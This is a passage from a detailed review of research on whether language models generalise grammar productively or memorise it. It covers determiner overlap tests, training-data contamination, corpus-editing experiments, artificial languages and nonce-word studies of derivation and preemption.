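| t5-base-strict-small-2023 | 0.657 | 0.420 | 0.341 | 0.483 | neither | 0.436 |

GPT-2's failure on the overlap test is not a sign that it memorised determiner-noun pairs, because it had too much overlap. A learner that can only repeat stored pairs should have too little, as Yang's memory simulation did. None of the 45 models failed the test by using too few nouns with both determiners.

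The way Vázquez Martínez and Yang calculate bias explains some of the excess. Suppose a noun occurs twice, and one model gives "the" a probability of 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in the other, because different determiners suit the two conversations. Its overlap is 1 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.82. Another model gives 0.5 both times and has an overlap of 0.5. On average each model uses "the" once and "a" once, so both have a bias of 0.5 and the formula gives them the same expected overlap. A model whose predictions depend more on context is therefore more likely to exceed the expected value and fail.

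Excess overlap does not prove that a model uses context well, because overlap rises whenever a model uses a noun with both determiners, whether or not either choice suits the conversation. The model with the highest overlap in the study (0.420), t5-base-strict-small-2023, matched the children's determiner only 43.6% of the time. Always choosing "a" would have matched it 58% of the time.

Four models, including BabyBERTa-2, passed only because they nearly always chose the same determiner, which for BabyBERTa-2 was "a". Without those four, 26 passes remain. A fifth model, with a bias of 0.98, failed because its overlap was 0.062 instead of 0.054. With a fixed bias of 0.82, the expected overlap would have been about 0.26, and all five would have failed by a wide margin.

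### What the conversation test adds

The models that score near 0.43 on the conversation test do worse than a program that relies only on which determiner each noun usually takes. Vázquez Martínez and Yang write that such models seem to choose determiners at random, regardless of what the speakers are referring to. That description fits ltgbert-10m-2024 better than gpt-bert-babylm-small, whose high bias and low agreement with the children suggest that it mostly chose one determiner.

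The RoBERTa models show the difference between the two tests most clearly, because they include versions trained on very different amounts of text. The figures below are averages over the versions of each size.

| Training text | Versions | Passed overlap test | Changes of determiner | Agreement with child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 3 | 2 | 0.470 | 59% |
| 10 million words | 3 | 3 | 0.351 | 73% |
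| 100 million words | 3 | 2 | 0.278 | 79% |
| 1 billion words | 3 | 2 | 0.282 | 80% |
| About 30 billion words | 1 | 1 | 0.239 | 85% |

The conversation score gets closer to the human level as the training text grows, apart from a plateau between 100 million and a billion words. The overlap test does not detect this improvement. Two of the three models trained on a million words passed it, although they agreed with the children barely more often than a model that always says "a". These networks were also smaller than the others, so not all of the difference comes from the amount of text.

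Models with similar scores also get different results on the conversation test. GPT-2 fails at 0.252, while roberta-base passes at 0.239. The larger roberta-large fails at 0.270. With only twelve children, a small difference between models can decide whether they pass, so the finding that two models pass both tests is less stable than the trend in the table.

### Limits of the children's sentences

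Testing models on the children's sentences gives every model the same nouns the same number of times. Differences in vocabulary, which caused so much trouble in comparisons of children with adults, therefore cannot affect comparisons between models. But the models never choose a noun, so the test can't show whether a model would produce "the blicket" after meeting "a blicket" unless a child happened to say "blicket". It also can't distinguish a new determiner-noun pair from one that is common in the training data.

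The tests also don't show how a model chooses a determiner. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) examines six models trained on German, where the word for "the" depends on the gender and case of the noun. "Der", for example, goes with masculine nouns as subjects and with feminine nouns in the dative. For each pair of gender and case combinations, the researchers found the change to a model's parameters that made it swap one article for another. If the model applied a rule based on gender and case, a change learned for one combination should not affect the others. But the changes often affected articles in unrelated combinations, and many of the most affected parameters were the same. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. However, a model might work out gender and case correctly and then use the same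 parameters to write "der" in both situations, so that changing those parameters for one would also affect the other.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang did not test any model with a billion or more parameters because one run through the 45 models took about 14 days. Their results do not show how the much larger models behind current chatbots would perform. Those models' later training for conversation could also affect how they respond to such tests.

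### Test sentences in the training data

Vázquez Martínez and Yang found transcripts of the Manchester children in both BabyLM training sets. Many of the models had therefore trained on the sentences they were tested on. A model that had memorised the transcripts could reproduce the children's choices and pass both tests without any productive grammar. The four models that agreed most often with the children, between 87% and 90% of the time, had all trained on the Manchester data.

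However, contamination doesn't explain the overall results. Half of the 30 models that passed the overlap test, including the two models that passed both tests, had not trained on the Manchester data. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether GPT-2 did, because its training data are not public. A test that needs no access to the training data is convenient for such models, but without that access nobody can check whether the data include the test sentences.

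A comparison of two models suggests that the rest of the training text can matter more than the presence of the test sentences. ltg-bert-bnc and ltg-bert-babylm are the same size and were trained on the same number of words, but only ltg-bert-babylm had the Manchester transcripts in its data. It agreed with the children 77% of the time and changed the determiner in 31% of cases, compared with 87% and 22.5% for ltg-bert-bnc. Vázquez Martínez and Yang do not know why some models trained on a lot of text meet the human standard and others don't.

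## What do experiments that change the training data add?

The training texts of ltg-bert-bnc and ltg-bert-babylm differ in many ways, so comparing the two models cannot show which difference made one of them better at choosing determiners. Studies of finished models often have this problem. A corpus search showed that "the bouillon" was new to the model that wrote it, but it did not show which training sentences had made the phrase possible. The model may have relied on "a bouillon", on "the soup", or on something nobody searched for.

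Researchers can test such explanations by removing or altering one kind of sentence in the corpus, training a new model of the same design on the edited text, and comparing it with a model trained on the original. They usually train several models on each version, because a network's random starting settings also affect what it learns. A comparable experiment on children would require keeping one kind of sentence from them for years.

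Removing every instance of a construction from the training data also rules out copying. A model that still handles the construction must have put it together from other material, by joining stored pieces, by analogy or through an abstract category.

### Learning "a beautiful five days" without an example

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", where a singular article goes with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, chose this construction because it is rare. They found it 2,448 times in a 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, in about 0.02% of utterances.

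They trained transformers on this corpus and tested them on 2,027 instances that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that do not occur in the training text. For each one, they compared the correct phrase with four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The model succeeded only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. Raw probabilities would favour short phrases and common words, so the score was

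(1/n) × log [p(phrase | preceding words) / p₀(phrase)],

where n is the number of tokens, p is the model's probability and p₀ is the probability based on word frequencies alone.

Models trained on the original corpus succeeded about 70% of the time, and models trained on a corpus without the construction succeeded 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which assumes four independent comparisons. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a program that scored phrases at random would succeed one time in five. The 47% result is well above both figures. Bigram and four-gram models scored 0%, so counts of short word sequences do not explain the 47% result. GPT-2 XL and a version of Llama 2, both trained on much more text, scored 78% and 83%.

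Misra and Mahowald also replaced instances of the construction in the corpus with a scrambled version, "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus preferred the scrambled order to damaged versions of it only 37% of the time, even though it appeared more than 2,000 times in training. They scored about 43% on the real construction, which was absent from their training data. Something in the rest of English supports "a beautiful five days" but not the scrambled order.

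The models also learned some of the construction's limits. People accept "a mere five pencils" more readily than "a beautiful five pencils", and they reject "a blue five pencils", because "blue" describes each pencil separately. Models trained without the construction had similar preferences.

### Which related phrases helped

To find the source of this knowledge, Misra and Mahowald made further edits to the corpus, each based on a guess about what might help. They filled the gaps with other text from the corpus so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows how each edit affected scores for the construction when the corpus contained no examples of it.

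| Edit | Example of the affected text | Instances | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the same phrase with another determiner | "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | almost none |
| Remove "a few", "a couple" and similar words with a plural noun | "a few plums" | 55,373 | large |
| Remove these and other measures treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | large |
| Make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" or "an" | "a beautiful", "a five" | 571,874 | large |
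| Remove text at random | any | 571,874 | smaller |

The result for "the beautiful five days" is surprising because a learner that knows "the" and "a" can replace each other could get from this phrase to "a beautiful five days" in one step. The models apparently did not need the phrase. This doesn't prove that they lacked a link between the two determiners, because other sentences could have made up for the removed ones, and this was the smallest edit to the training data.

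The effect of balancing adjectives and numerals has a simpler explanation than abstraction. In the original corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do, so a model that had learned only that difference in frequency would prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days". Balancing was also the only edit that had much effect on the four-gram models.

The effect of the measure phrases is better evidence. Removing them made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average, and the four-gram models did not show this effect. A model could learn from "a few days" and "6 months is" that a quantity can count as one thing and so can take "a". It could also extend "a few days" by analogy, and this experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. When Misra and Mahowald left the examples of "a beautiful five days" in the corpus, the same edits had a much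 smaller effect.

Finally, they tested whether variety in the slots helps. They divided the 2,448 instances into two equal sets, one with few different words in the slots and one with many, and trained models on each. Models trained on the varied set gave higher scores to new instances. The difference held for adjectives and nouns but not for numerals. Usage-based linguists had predicted this effect, reasoning that a slot that holds many different words is probably open to others. But a varied set is also more likely to contain a word that resembles the one in the test phrase, so a learner that works by analogy would benefit too.

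### Indirect evidence for other constructions

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence, the sentences that contain a pattern, from indirect evidence, the other sentences from which a learner has to infer it. Patil and colleagues (2024) tested the importance of direct evidence on a larger scale. In their method, filtered corpus training, they remove the direct evidence for a grammatical phenomenon from a Wikipedia corpus and retrain the model. Across 15 phenomena, accuracy usually fell only modestly.

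Some of the filters test productivity in the strict sense. To test agreement between determiners and nouns, Patil and colleagues removed phrases like "this sketch" only when the noun was in the test. The training data still contained "this" and "those" with other nouns, so the models had to extend the pattern to the test nouns.

These experiments show that indirect evidence must exist, but they don't identify it, and Misra and Mahowald could test only the phrases they had thought of. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it without a guess. Using the 15 phenomena and filters of Patil and colleagues, they proceeded as follows:

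1. They trained five models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.
2. For each phenomenon, they estimated how much every training sentence had strengthened a model's preference for correct test sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" over "Raymond is selling this sketches". The estimate, called an influence function, compares the direction in which a sentence pushes the model's settings with the direction that would improve the preference.
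3. They set aside the direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.
4. They retrained the models without these sentences, and again without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon hardly affected the others, with a median loss of 0.3 points.

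The influential sentences shared little vocabulary with the test sentences but much more of their structure. They met some of the structural conditions in the filters at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For "this sketch", one influential sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products". Similar structure seems to matter more than similar words, which is hard to explain if the models extend patterns only between words that resemble each other. But the losses tended to be largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases the removal may only have changed preferences tied to the templates of the test sentences.

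Other studies found a smaller role for indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues cite *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* as an example of weak generalisation, along with several studies in which models failed to generalise to some constructions at all.

A study of verbs of giving shows the relative weight of the two kinds of evidence most clearly. English speakers can say "She gave the boy a book" or "She gave a book to the boy", and they tend to choose the order that puts the shorter phrase first. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) edited 88 million words of BabyLM text to find out where models get this preference. The table shows how strongly the length of the two phrases predicted each model's choice. A negative correlation means the model tended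 to prefer the shorter phrase first.

| Training corpus | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unedited | −0.43 |
| Every sentence of giving appears in both orders | −0.33 |
| No sentences of giving | −0.24 |
| No sentences of giving and no others with two phrases after the verb | −0.22 |
| Every sentence of giving appears in the opposite order | 0.03 |

Removing every sentence of the relevant type that the filter could find made the preference much weaker but did not eliminate it. In a regression that controlled for other influences, the effect of length fell to between a quarter and a third of its original size.

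Yao and colleagues then reordered the phrases in every remaining sentence. Models trained with shorter phrases first throughout the corpus also preferred the shorter phrase first after verbs of giving. When longer phrases came first and the main word of each phrase came last, as in some other languages, they preferred the longer phrase first. The models had applied a general ordering pattern to a sentence type missing from their training data.

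Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, added material to the input instead of removing it. They showed models trained on child-directed speech an invented verb in one sentence, such as "She pilked the ball to mommy", and measured the probability of the verb in the other order, "She pilked mommy the ball". By varying the first sentence, they derived two predictions about children. Whether a child extends a new verb to the other order should depend on how well the order of the two phrases after the verb matches the phrases' prominence, which involves features like whether they refer to people and whether they are pronouns. The phrase right after the verb should also matter more than the second one. Misra and Kim designed experiments to test both predictions with children, who may learn differently from the models.

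### Verbs that resist the passive

A productive speaker also needs to know when a pattern doesn't apply. English speakers can make most transitive verbs passive, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" sounds wrong. Lack of exposure alone can't explain this, because speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which few of them have heard either. Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, investigated how a learner finds out that "last" is an exception.

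They asked English speakers to rate active and passive sentences from 0 to 100, and defined a verb's passive drop as the difference between the two ratings. The passive drop averaged 8.9 points for verbs like "hit" and "drop" and 61.9 for verbs of duration like "last". They then trained GPT-2-style models on 100 million words of web text and calculated each verb's passive drop from the models' log probabilities. These values had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ones. With an older, noisier set of ratings of 475 verbs, the correlation was only 0.42.

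Leong and Linzen tested two explanations for why some verbs are exceptions to the passive. Under entrenchment, a learner who often meets a verb in the active and hardly ever in the passive concludes that the passive is unacceptable. Under affectedness, the verb's meaning matters, and the passive suits verbs that describe a change to their object. A meeting that lasts an hour does not change the hour, so "last" is a poor fit for the passive. Verbs with low affectedness are also rare in the passive, so the two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary text.

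To test entrenchment, they removed sentences containing an ordinary verb, mostly passives, until its ratio of actives to passives matched that of a verb that resists the passive. For example, "drop" occurred in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences, while "last" occurred in 723 and 4. They kept 3,253 active and 18 passive sentences with "drop", which gave both verbs a ratio of about 181 to 1. To test affectedness, they left the passives unchanged and put the resistant verb into active sentences written with an ordinary verb, so that in some sentences a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. They removed the same number of the resistant verb's original sentences to keep its frequency the same.

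| Edit | Change in the edited verb's passive drop |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment: remove most passives of an ordinary verb | +2 to +4 |
| Affectedness: replace 30% of a resistant verb's active sentences | −1.25 |
| Affectedness: replace 70% of a resistant verb's active sentences | −2.53 |

If these are natural logarithms, the entrenchment edit made the passive between 7 and 55 times less probable relative to the active. The affectedness edits made it about 3.5 and 13 times more probable. In the affectedness experiment, verbs that Leong and Linzen did not edit changed by less than 0.2 points on average. In most cases, the entrenchment edit did not make an ordinary verb as resistant to the passive as the verb it was edited to imitate, so frequency can't be the only evidence the models used.

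Each edit changed more than the factor it was meant to test. Removing passives of "drop" also removes examples of "was dropped by", so the model could give that phrase a lower probability from word counts alone, without any inference from its absence. Putting "last" into sentences about dropping things gives it new neighbouring words of every kind, so the model may treat it like "drop" without representing whether the object changes. The affectedness edit worked for "cost" and "resemble" but not consistently for "last", probably because 87% of the uses of "last" are in other kinds of sentence, which the edit did not change.

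In their last experiment, Leong and Linzen tried to avoid these problems by adding an invented verb to the corpus, only in active sentences. It appeared between 0 and 2,000 times, either in sentences where the object changes, like "The thief robbed the jewelry store", or in sentences where it does not, like "The dog feared the sound of thunder". The verb's passive drop rose with the number of active sentences, as entrenchment predicts. But the scores of sentences with the verb also rose as it became more familiar, so the larger drop doesn't show that the passive became less probable. The passive's score may have risen too, but by less than the active's.

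Affectedness had a small and barely significant effect (p = 0.049). The hypothesis predicts a smaller passive drop for verbs whose objects change, but the measured drop was larger. Leong and Linzen nevertheless count the experiment as support for affectedness. The two groups of models also had different test sentences, which could have produced a difference this small. The evidence that meaning matters therefore comes mainly from the earlier edit. Leong and Linzen found no interaction between the two factors, and suggest that competing expressions, such as "Two hours were required for the meeting", may be a further source of evidence.

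### A language in which every sentence is known

With an edited English corpus, nobody can list all the grammatical sentences that the model has not seen. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used an artificial language small enough to list them all. It has 60 words in six classes of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of the classes A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a word from class U at the beginning or the end. They trained small transformers on half of the 100,000 possible sequences from A to E and set aside others for testing. With the U words added, the training set had a million sentences.

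They measured how many bits of information a sentence carries for a model, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to it. Each additional bit halves the probability. The last row of the table is not in their paper but follows from the size of the training set.

| Learner | Bits for a training sentence | Bits for an unseen grammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 | 35.44 |
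| Knows the grammar perfectly | 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 | 20.93 |
| Knows only the list of training sentences | log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 | infinite |

A model that follows only the grammar gives seen and unseen sentences the same probability. If the surprisal of training sentences falls below 20.93 bits, the model must have stored information about which sentences were in its training data. Memorisation can lower the surprisal of training sentences by at most one bit on average, but it can make unseen sentences extremely improbable.

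Early in training, the values for seen and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three model sizes. The smallest model then stayed near this level. In the larger two, training sentences became more probable than the grammar alone would justify, and unseen ones became less probable. Wang and colleagues conclude that generalisation comes first and memorisation later. This contradicts Morris and colleagues' earlier proposal that models memorise first and generalise only after they run out of capacity.

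Wang and colleagues also compared individual seen sentences with unseen grammatical ones. If memory plays no part, a seen sentence should be more probable than an unseen one about half the time, and early in training this held for all three models. By the end, the share was only modestly above half in the smallest model, about 88% in the middle one and nearly 100% in the largest. Unseen sentences therefore became less probable than seen ones mainly in the models with enough capacity to memorise.

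The late stage may matter less for models trained on most of their text only a few times. The experiment ran for a million steps of 128 sentences each, or 128 passes through the training set. The first comparison came before the end of the first pass. Wang and colleagues also used none of the common techniques that discourage memorisation. But a model may memorise often repeated passages while still generalising about everything else.

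Early generalisation in this language is also weaker evidence of productivity than it seems. The 50,000 training sequences contain each possible pair of neighbouring words, such as a particular A word followed by a particular B word, about 500 times. A program that stored only a list of these pairs would give unseen sentences almost exactly the same probability as a perfect grammar would.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues does involve new pairs. It uses a second language, in which every word of class M can precede every word of class N, and every P word can precede every Q word. Each class has 50 words, and each pair occurs only once in the data. After the test pairs are removed, each M word appears with about 40 of the 50 N words. The models soon gave nearly all the probability after M words to the N class as a whole. A model that had only memorized the 40 or so N words seen with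 each M word would produce the same total, so this result doesn't show that the models expected the missing pairs.

A further measurement gives better evidence that the model learned a class. Wang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the M words and of the P words, then gave the model invented embeddings on the line between the two averages. The model predicted N words from points near the M average and Q words from points near the P average, even though no word in the language had those embeddings. This pattern appeared within the first few hundred training steps. In the largest model it later vanished, while predictions for real words remained well above chance. That model ended up with reliable knowledge of individual words but lost the general region that had covered the class.

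The two artificial languages are much more regular than real ones. All words in a class are equally common, so the languages lack the Zipfian distribution that makes most combinations rare in real languages. The words are also interchangeable, so none behaves like "last" or resembles some members of its class more than others. An analogy and a rule for the whole class therefore make the same predictions, and the order in which the models learned may not carry over to English.

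### Missed sentences, small models and cost

For English, the conclusions depend on how many instances of a construction the filters miss. In a hand-checked sample, Misra and Mahowald's filter found 17 of 18 instances of their construction. To check whether a few hundred missed instances could matter, they replaced 300 of the known ones with a scrambled version, and the models learned almost nothing extra about the scrambled order. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the rest of English supports the real construction, so 300 real examples could teach a model more than 300 scrambled ones.

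Yao and colleagues found one missed sentence of giving in a random sample of 4,000, which suggests about 2,250 in the whole corpus. They added about as many sentences in the opposite order to offset them. Leong and Linzen's filter missed about 5% of passives, and 2% of the sentences it labelled passive were not passive. Dai and colleagues did not check their indirect evidence by hand, so some of their 60,000 sentences may have contained the phenomenon itself.

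Even a perfect filter leaves indirect evidence in the corpus. If a model trained without one source of evidence does equally well, it may have relied on another, so an edit that has no effect doesn't show that the removed sentences were useless. Dai and colleagues mention the same weakness in influence functions, which can miss sentences that matter only as a group.

The models in these experiments are small, mostly because each edit to the training data requires training a new model. Leong and Linzen report training 125 models for their two main editing experiments, with two days of training per model. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of 67 million parameters each, which took about 5,700 GPU hours, and say that they did not have the resources to repeat this at a larger scale. They cite one study in which training data affected small and large models in similar ways, and another in which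 the text that influenced larger models shared fewer words with the test.

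## Do invented words separate rules from analogies and stored exceptions?

Editing a corpus takes a lot of work, and filters miss some sentences. An invented word, or nonce word, avoids both problems because there is nothing to remove. The psychologist Jean Berko introduced this kind of test in 1958. She showed children aged four to seven a drawing of a bird-like creature, told them it was a "wug", then showed them two and had them finish the sentence "There are two ...". Most children said "wugs". They had never heard that plural, so they could not have been repeating it.

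The same reasoning applies to a language model only if the word is new to the model. GPT-2's training data contained every three-letter nonsense word that McCoy and colleagues looked up, so researchers still have to search the training data for their nonce words, though not for every combination a model might write. Even a word that is missing from the corpus consists of familiar pieces, so using one rules out copying the whole word but not reusing its parts. For example, a model might split the invented adjective "tegornable" into "teg", "orn" and "able". Its training data contains "able" and "ability" in thousands of words, and it could build "tegornability" from those pieces.

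The amount of text in a language probably matters too. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2026) reports the result in its title for a new version of Berko's test, and larger communities of speakers usually write more.

### Three ways to form a word

A child could arrive at "wugs" by a rule or by analogy. A rule depends only on a general property of the word, such as being a noun, and applies however often the speaker has heard the word. In analogy, the child remembers particular words, such as "bug" and "bugs" or "rug" and "rugs", and treats "wug" the same way. Both methods produce "elephants", so we can't tell from correct regular plurals, including those GPT-2 coined, which method produced them.

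Speakers must also store exceptions such as "children" and "went". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, among others, proposed a dual mechanism in which rules produce regular forms and memory supplies irregular ones, with some help from analogy. Invented words can reveal analogy when a pattern varies. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) give the example of "spling" in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*. People often judge its past tense to be "splang" because "spling" resembles "sing" and "ring", although "-ed" is much more common.

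### Nouns in "-ity" and "-ness"

Hofmann and colleagues studied how English forms nouns from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness", which involves both regular and variable patterns. The choice of suffix depends partly on how the adjective ends. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"). Those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" and "manipulativeness".

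Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, as the Pythia models were. They used a program to generate 50 adjectives for each of the four endings by chaining letter pairs typical of real adjectives. Neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occur in the Pile. For each adjective, they compared the probabilities GPT-J gave the two possible nouns, using 12 prompts.

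They also trained two much simpler programs on the adjective-noun pairs in the Pile. The rule program merges similar pairs into increasingly general rules, records how reliable each rule is, and applies the most reliable one that fits a new adjective. The analogy program stores all the pairs, adds up the new adjective's similarity to every stored adjective that takes "-ity", does the same for "-ness", and picks the ending with the higher total. Each program has a type version, which counts every word once, and a token version, which counts every occurrence. The table shows how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J.

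| Ending | Invented example | Rule, types | Rule, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

Both programs always chose "-ity" after the regular ending "-able" and "-ness" after the regular ending "-ish", so these endings don't distinguish the programs. After "-ish", GPT-J chose "-ity" only in "turgeishity" and "prienishity", and only under a single prompt. After "-able", it agreed with the programs 89.3% of the time, so it chose "-ness" about one time in nine, although Hofmann and colleagues write that it chose "-ity".

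These results rule out the simplest dual mechanism, which the study's 2024 preprint describes. Under that mechanism, the only rule is to add "-ness" and speakers memorise every noun in "-ity", so a new adjective could only take "-ness". But GPT-J gave "-ity" to most of the invented adjectives in "-able". A narrower rule that assigns "-ity" after particular endings would still fit the results.

For the variable endings, the token version of the analogy program matched GPT-J best. For example, the rule program turns the invented adjective "pepulative" into a noun with "-ity", because it has a rule that adds "-ity" after "-tive". The type version of the analogy program also chooses "-ity", because adjectives in "-lative" form 88 nouns with "-ity" and 27 with "-ness". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the token version chooses "-ness",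 as GPT-J does.

The advantage of analogy is smaller than the paper's title suggests. For "-ive", the analogy program led the rule program by 2.6 percentage points, or about one adjective in 50, which was not statistically significant. For "-ous", it led the better rule version by 4.6 points, which was significant. The best program still disagreed with GPT-J about 30% of the time on both endings, and a different rule program might do better.

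Hofmann and colleagues then tested whether GPT-J handles at least the regular endings by rule. They took real adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred the attested noun. A speaker who can form regular nouns by rule does not need to store them, so on a rule-based account the noun's frequency should not matter. But GPT-J's preference was stronger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for nouns that occur at most 10 times. This held for every prompt and all ten adjective classes tested, although the effect was smaller for the most regular classes.

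The frequency effect shows that GPT-J stores information about individual regular nouns. Hofmann and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they conclude that GPT-J handles none of the classes by rule. Training raises a word's probability each time it occurs, so even a network that had learned a perfect rule would favour frequent nouns. In the artificial language with 60 words, the larger networks first learned the grammar and later stored individual sentences as well.

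### Counting words or counting occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also had 22 native speakers choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The next table shows how often each program or model agreed with the majority of speakers on the variable endings. Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to choose between the two nouns directly because they could not see its probabilities.

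| Ending | Rule, types | Rule, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 72% | 68% | 76% | 70% | 63.2% | 44% |
| -ous | 56% | 52% | 64% | 52% | 50.3% | 40% |

The type versions matched people better than the token versions, and both language models did worse than all four simple programs. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while the models rely on how often each word occurs. A single very common word such as "manipulativeness" should therefore influence a model much more than it influences a person.

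The GPT-4 figures are weaker evidence than those for GPT-J because the method was different and GPT-4's training data are secret. With 50 adjectives per ending, 40% and 44% are also close to chance. People may have been almost evenly divided on some adjectives, and in those cases a margin of one or two people would have decided which answer counted as correct.

A second comparison supports the conclusion about types and tokens. People rate rare words with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than rare words without them. GPT-J gave the words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than the others, and its probabilities closely followed word frequency. People who have never met "precancellation" can still recognise "cancellation" in it, but recognisable parts seem to help GPT-J less.

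### Coercion and statistical preemption

Usage-based linguists use two processes to explain how speakers extend constructions to words that don't normally fit them, and where they stop. In coercion, a listener reinterprets a word to suit its construction. Someone who hears "I drank the bottle" understands that the speaker drank the contents. In statistical preemption, a speaker keeps hearing one form where another would work equally well, and concludes that the other is not available. For example, people hear "the cat is asleep" rather than "the asleep cat", and "went" rather than "goed". Entrenchment, by contrast, depends on every use of a word, whether or not it expresses the same meaning.

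Bonial and colleagues tested both processes in seven models, the most capable of which was GPT-5.4, using real words and nonce words. They asked five of the models to choose the more natural of two sentences, and reversed the order of the sentences in half of the trials. For the other two, Qwen3-32B and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they counted the sentence with the higher probability as the model's choice.

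The coercion experiment had 60 pairs of sentences. With real words, a model chose between sentences such as "Mary drained the bottle", in which a container stands for its contents, and "Mary broke the wine", in which the contents stand for the container. With nonce words, four sentences first showed what the word meant. In one pair, Jim either rinses, corks and lifts a "glempkit" and then sips it, or blends, squirts and dissolves "tropmir" and then chips it. English speakers find the container-for-contents reading much more natural, and two native speakers chose it in 94% of the pairs with nonce words.

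Bonial and colleagues tested preemption with adjectives like "asleep", "afraid" and "aloft", which English speakers avoid before a noun. Each of 40 items paired such an adjective with a near-synonym, like "asleep" with "sleeping", and a model chose whether to put each adjective before the noun or in a relative clause ("the cat that was asleep"). In the nonce version, "asneld" replaced "asleep" and "blelming" replaced "sleeping". The table shows how often a model put words like "asleep" before the noun minus how often it put their near-synonyms there, in percentage points. A negative difference means that the model avoided putting words like "asleep" before the noun, as people do.

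| | Coercion, real words | Coercion, nonce words | Preemption gap, real words | Preemption gap, nonce words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% | −72.5 | +10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 60% | −55 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 66% | 55% | −35 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 85% | 0 | +45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 49% | −67.5 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 74% | 53% | −27.5 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 80% | 65% | −5 | +55 |
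| People | | 94% | −58 | −26 |

Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 came closest to human performance on coercion with nonce words, and Bonial and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise better. But the relation to size is loose, since the small base version of Llama scored higher than GPT-4o-mini. With 60 pairs, scores of 49% to 55% are no better than chance. The sentences also differ in their verbs, so a model might prefer "sipped" to "chipped" for reasons unrelated to what "glempkit" means. A model may also have learned that words for things people cork and rinse often follow "sip". That would be analogy with "bottle" and "glass" rather than an interpretation of what Jim drank.

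Other evidence suggests that models struggle to interpret constructions that contain invented words. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand constructions such as "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", which implies that helping Emma is harder. Even open models with 70 billion parameters struggled with some of the nine constructions, though GPT-5 understood most of them. When Oba and Sugawara replaced ordinary words with invented ones, the models' scores dropped substantially, while people still understood the sentences.

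### Invented adjectives that models fail to avoid

The preemption results were clearer. All five models that chose between sentences avoided putting real adjectives like "asleep" before the noun. The two models scored by probability showed almost no gap between the two kinds of adjective because they preferred the relative clause for nearly all of them. But both still penalised "the asleep cat" more than "the sleeping cat", as measured by the size of the difference in probability.

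With nonce adjectives, no model had a gap like the −26 points that Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg found for people in an earlier experiment. The gaps for the five models that chose between sentences were probably close to zero, ranging from −7.5 points (three items out of 40) to +12.5 points (five items). Qwen3-32B and the base version of Llama put words like "asneld" before the noun much more often than words like "blelming", the opposite of what people do. Their scores may partly reflect how they split the invented words into pieces.

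Bonial and colleagues asked three models to classify the nonce adjectives, and the models did so correctly 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers therefore conclude that models recognise the category but don't use it when choosing a sentence. The two results are compatible because, as Futrell and Mahowald observed, a model may use different mechanisms to answer a question about grammar and to produce text.

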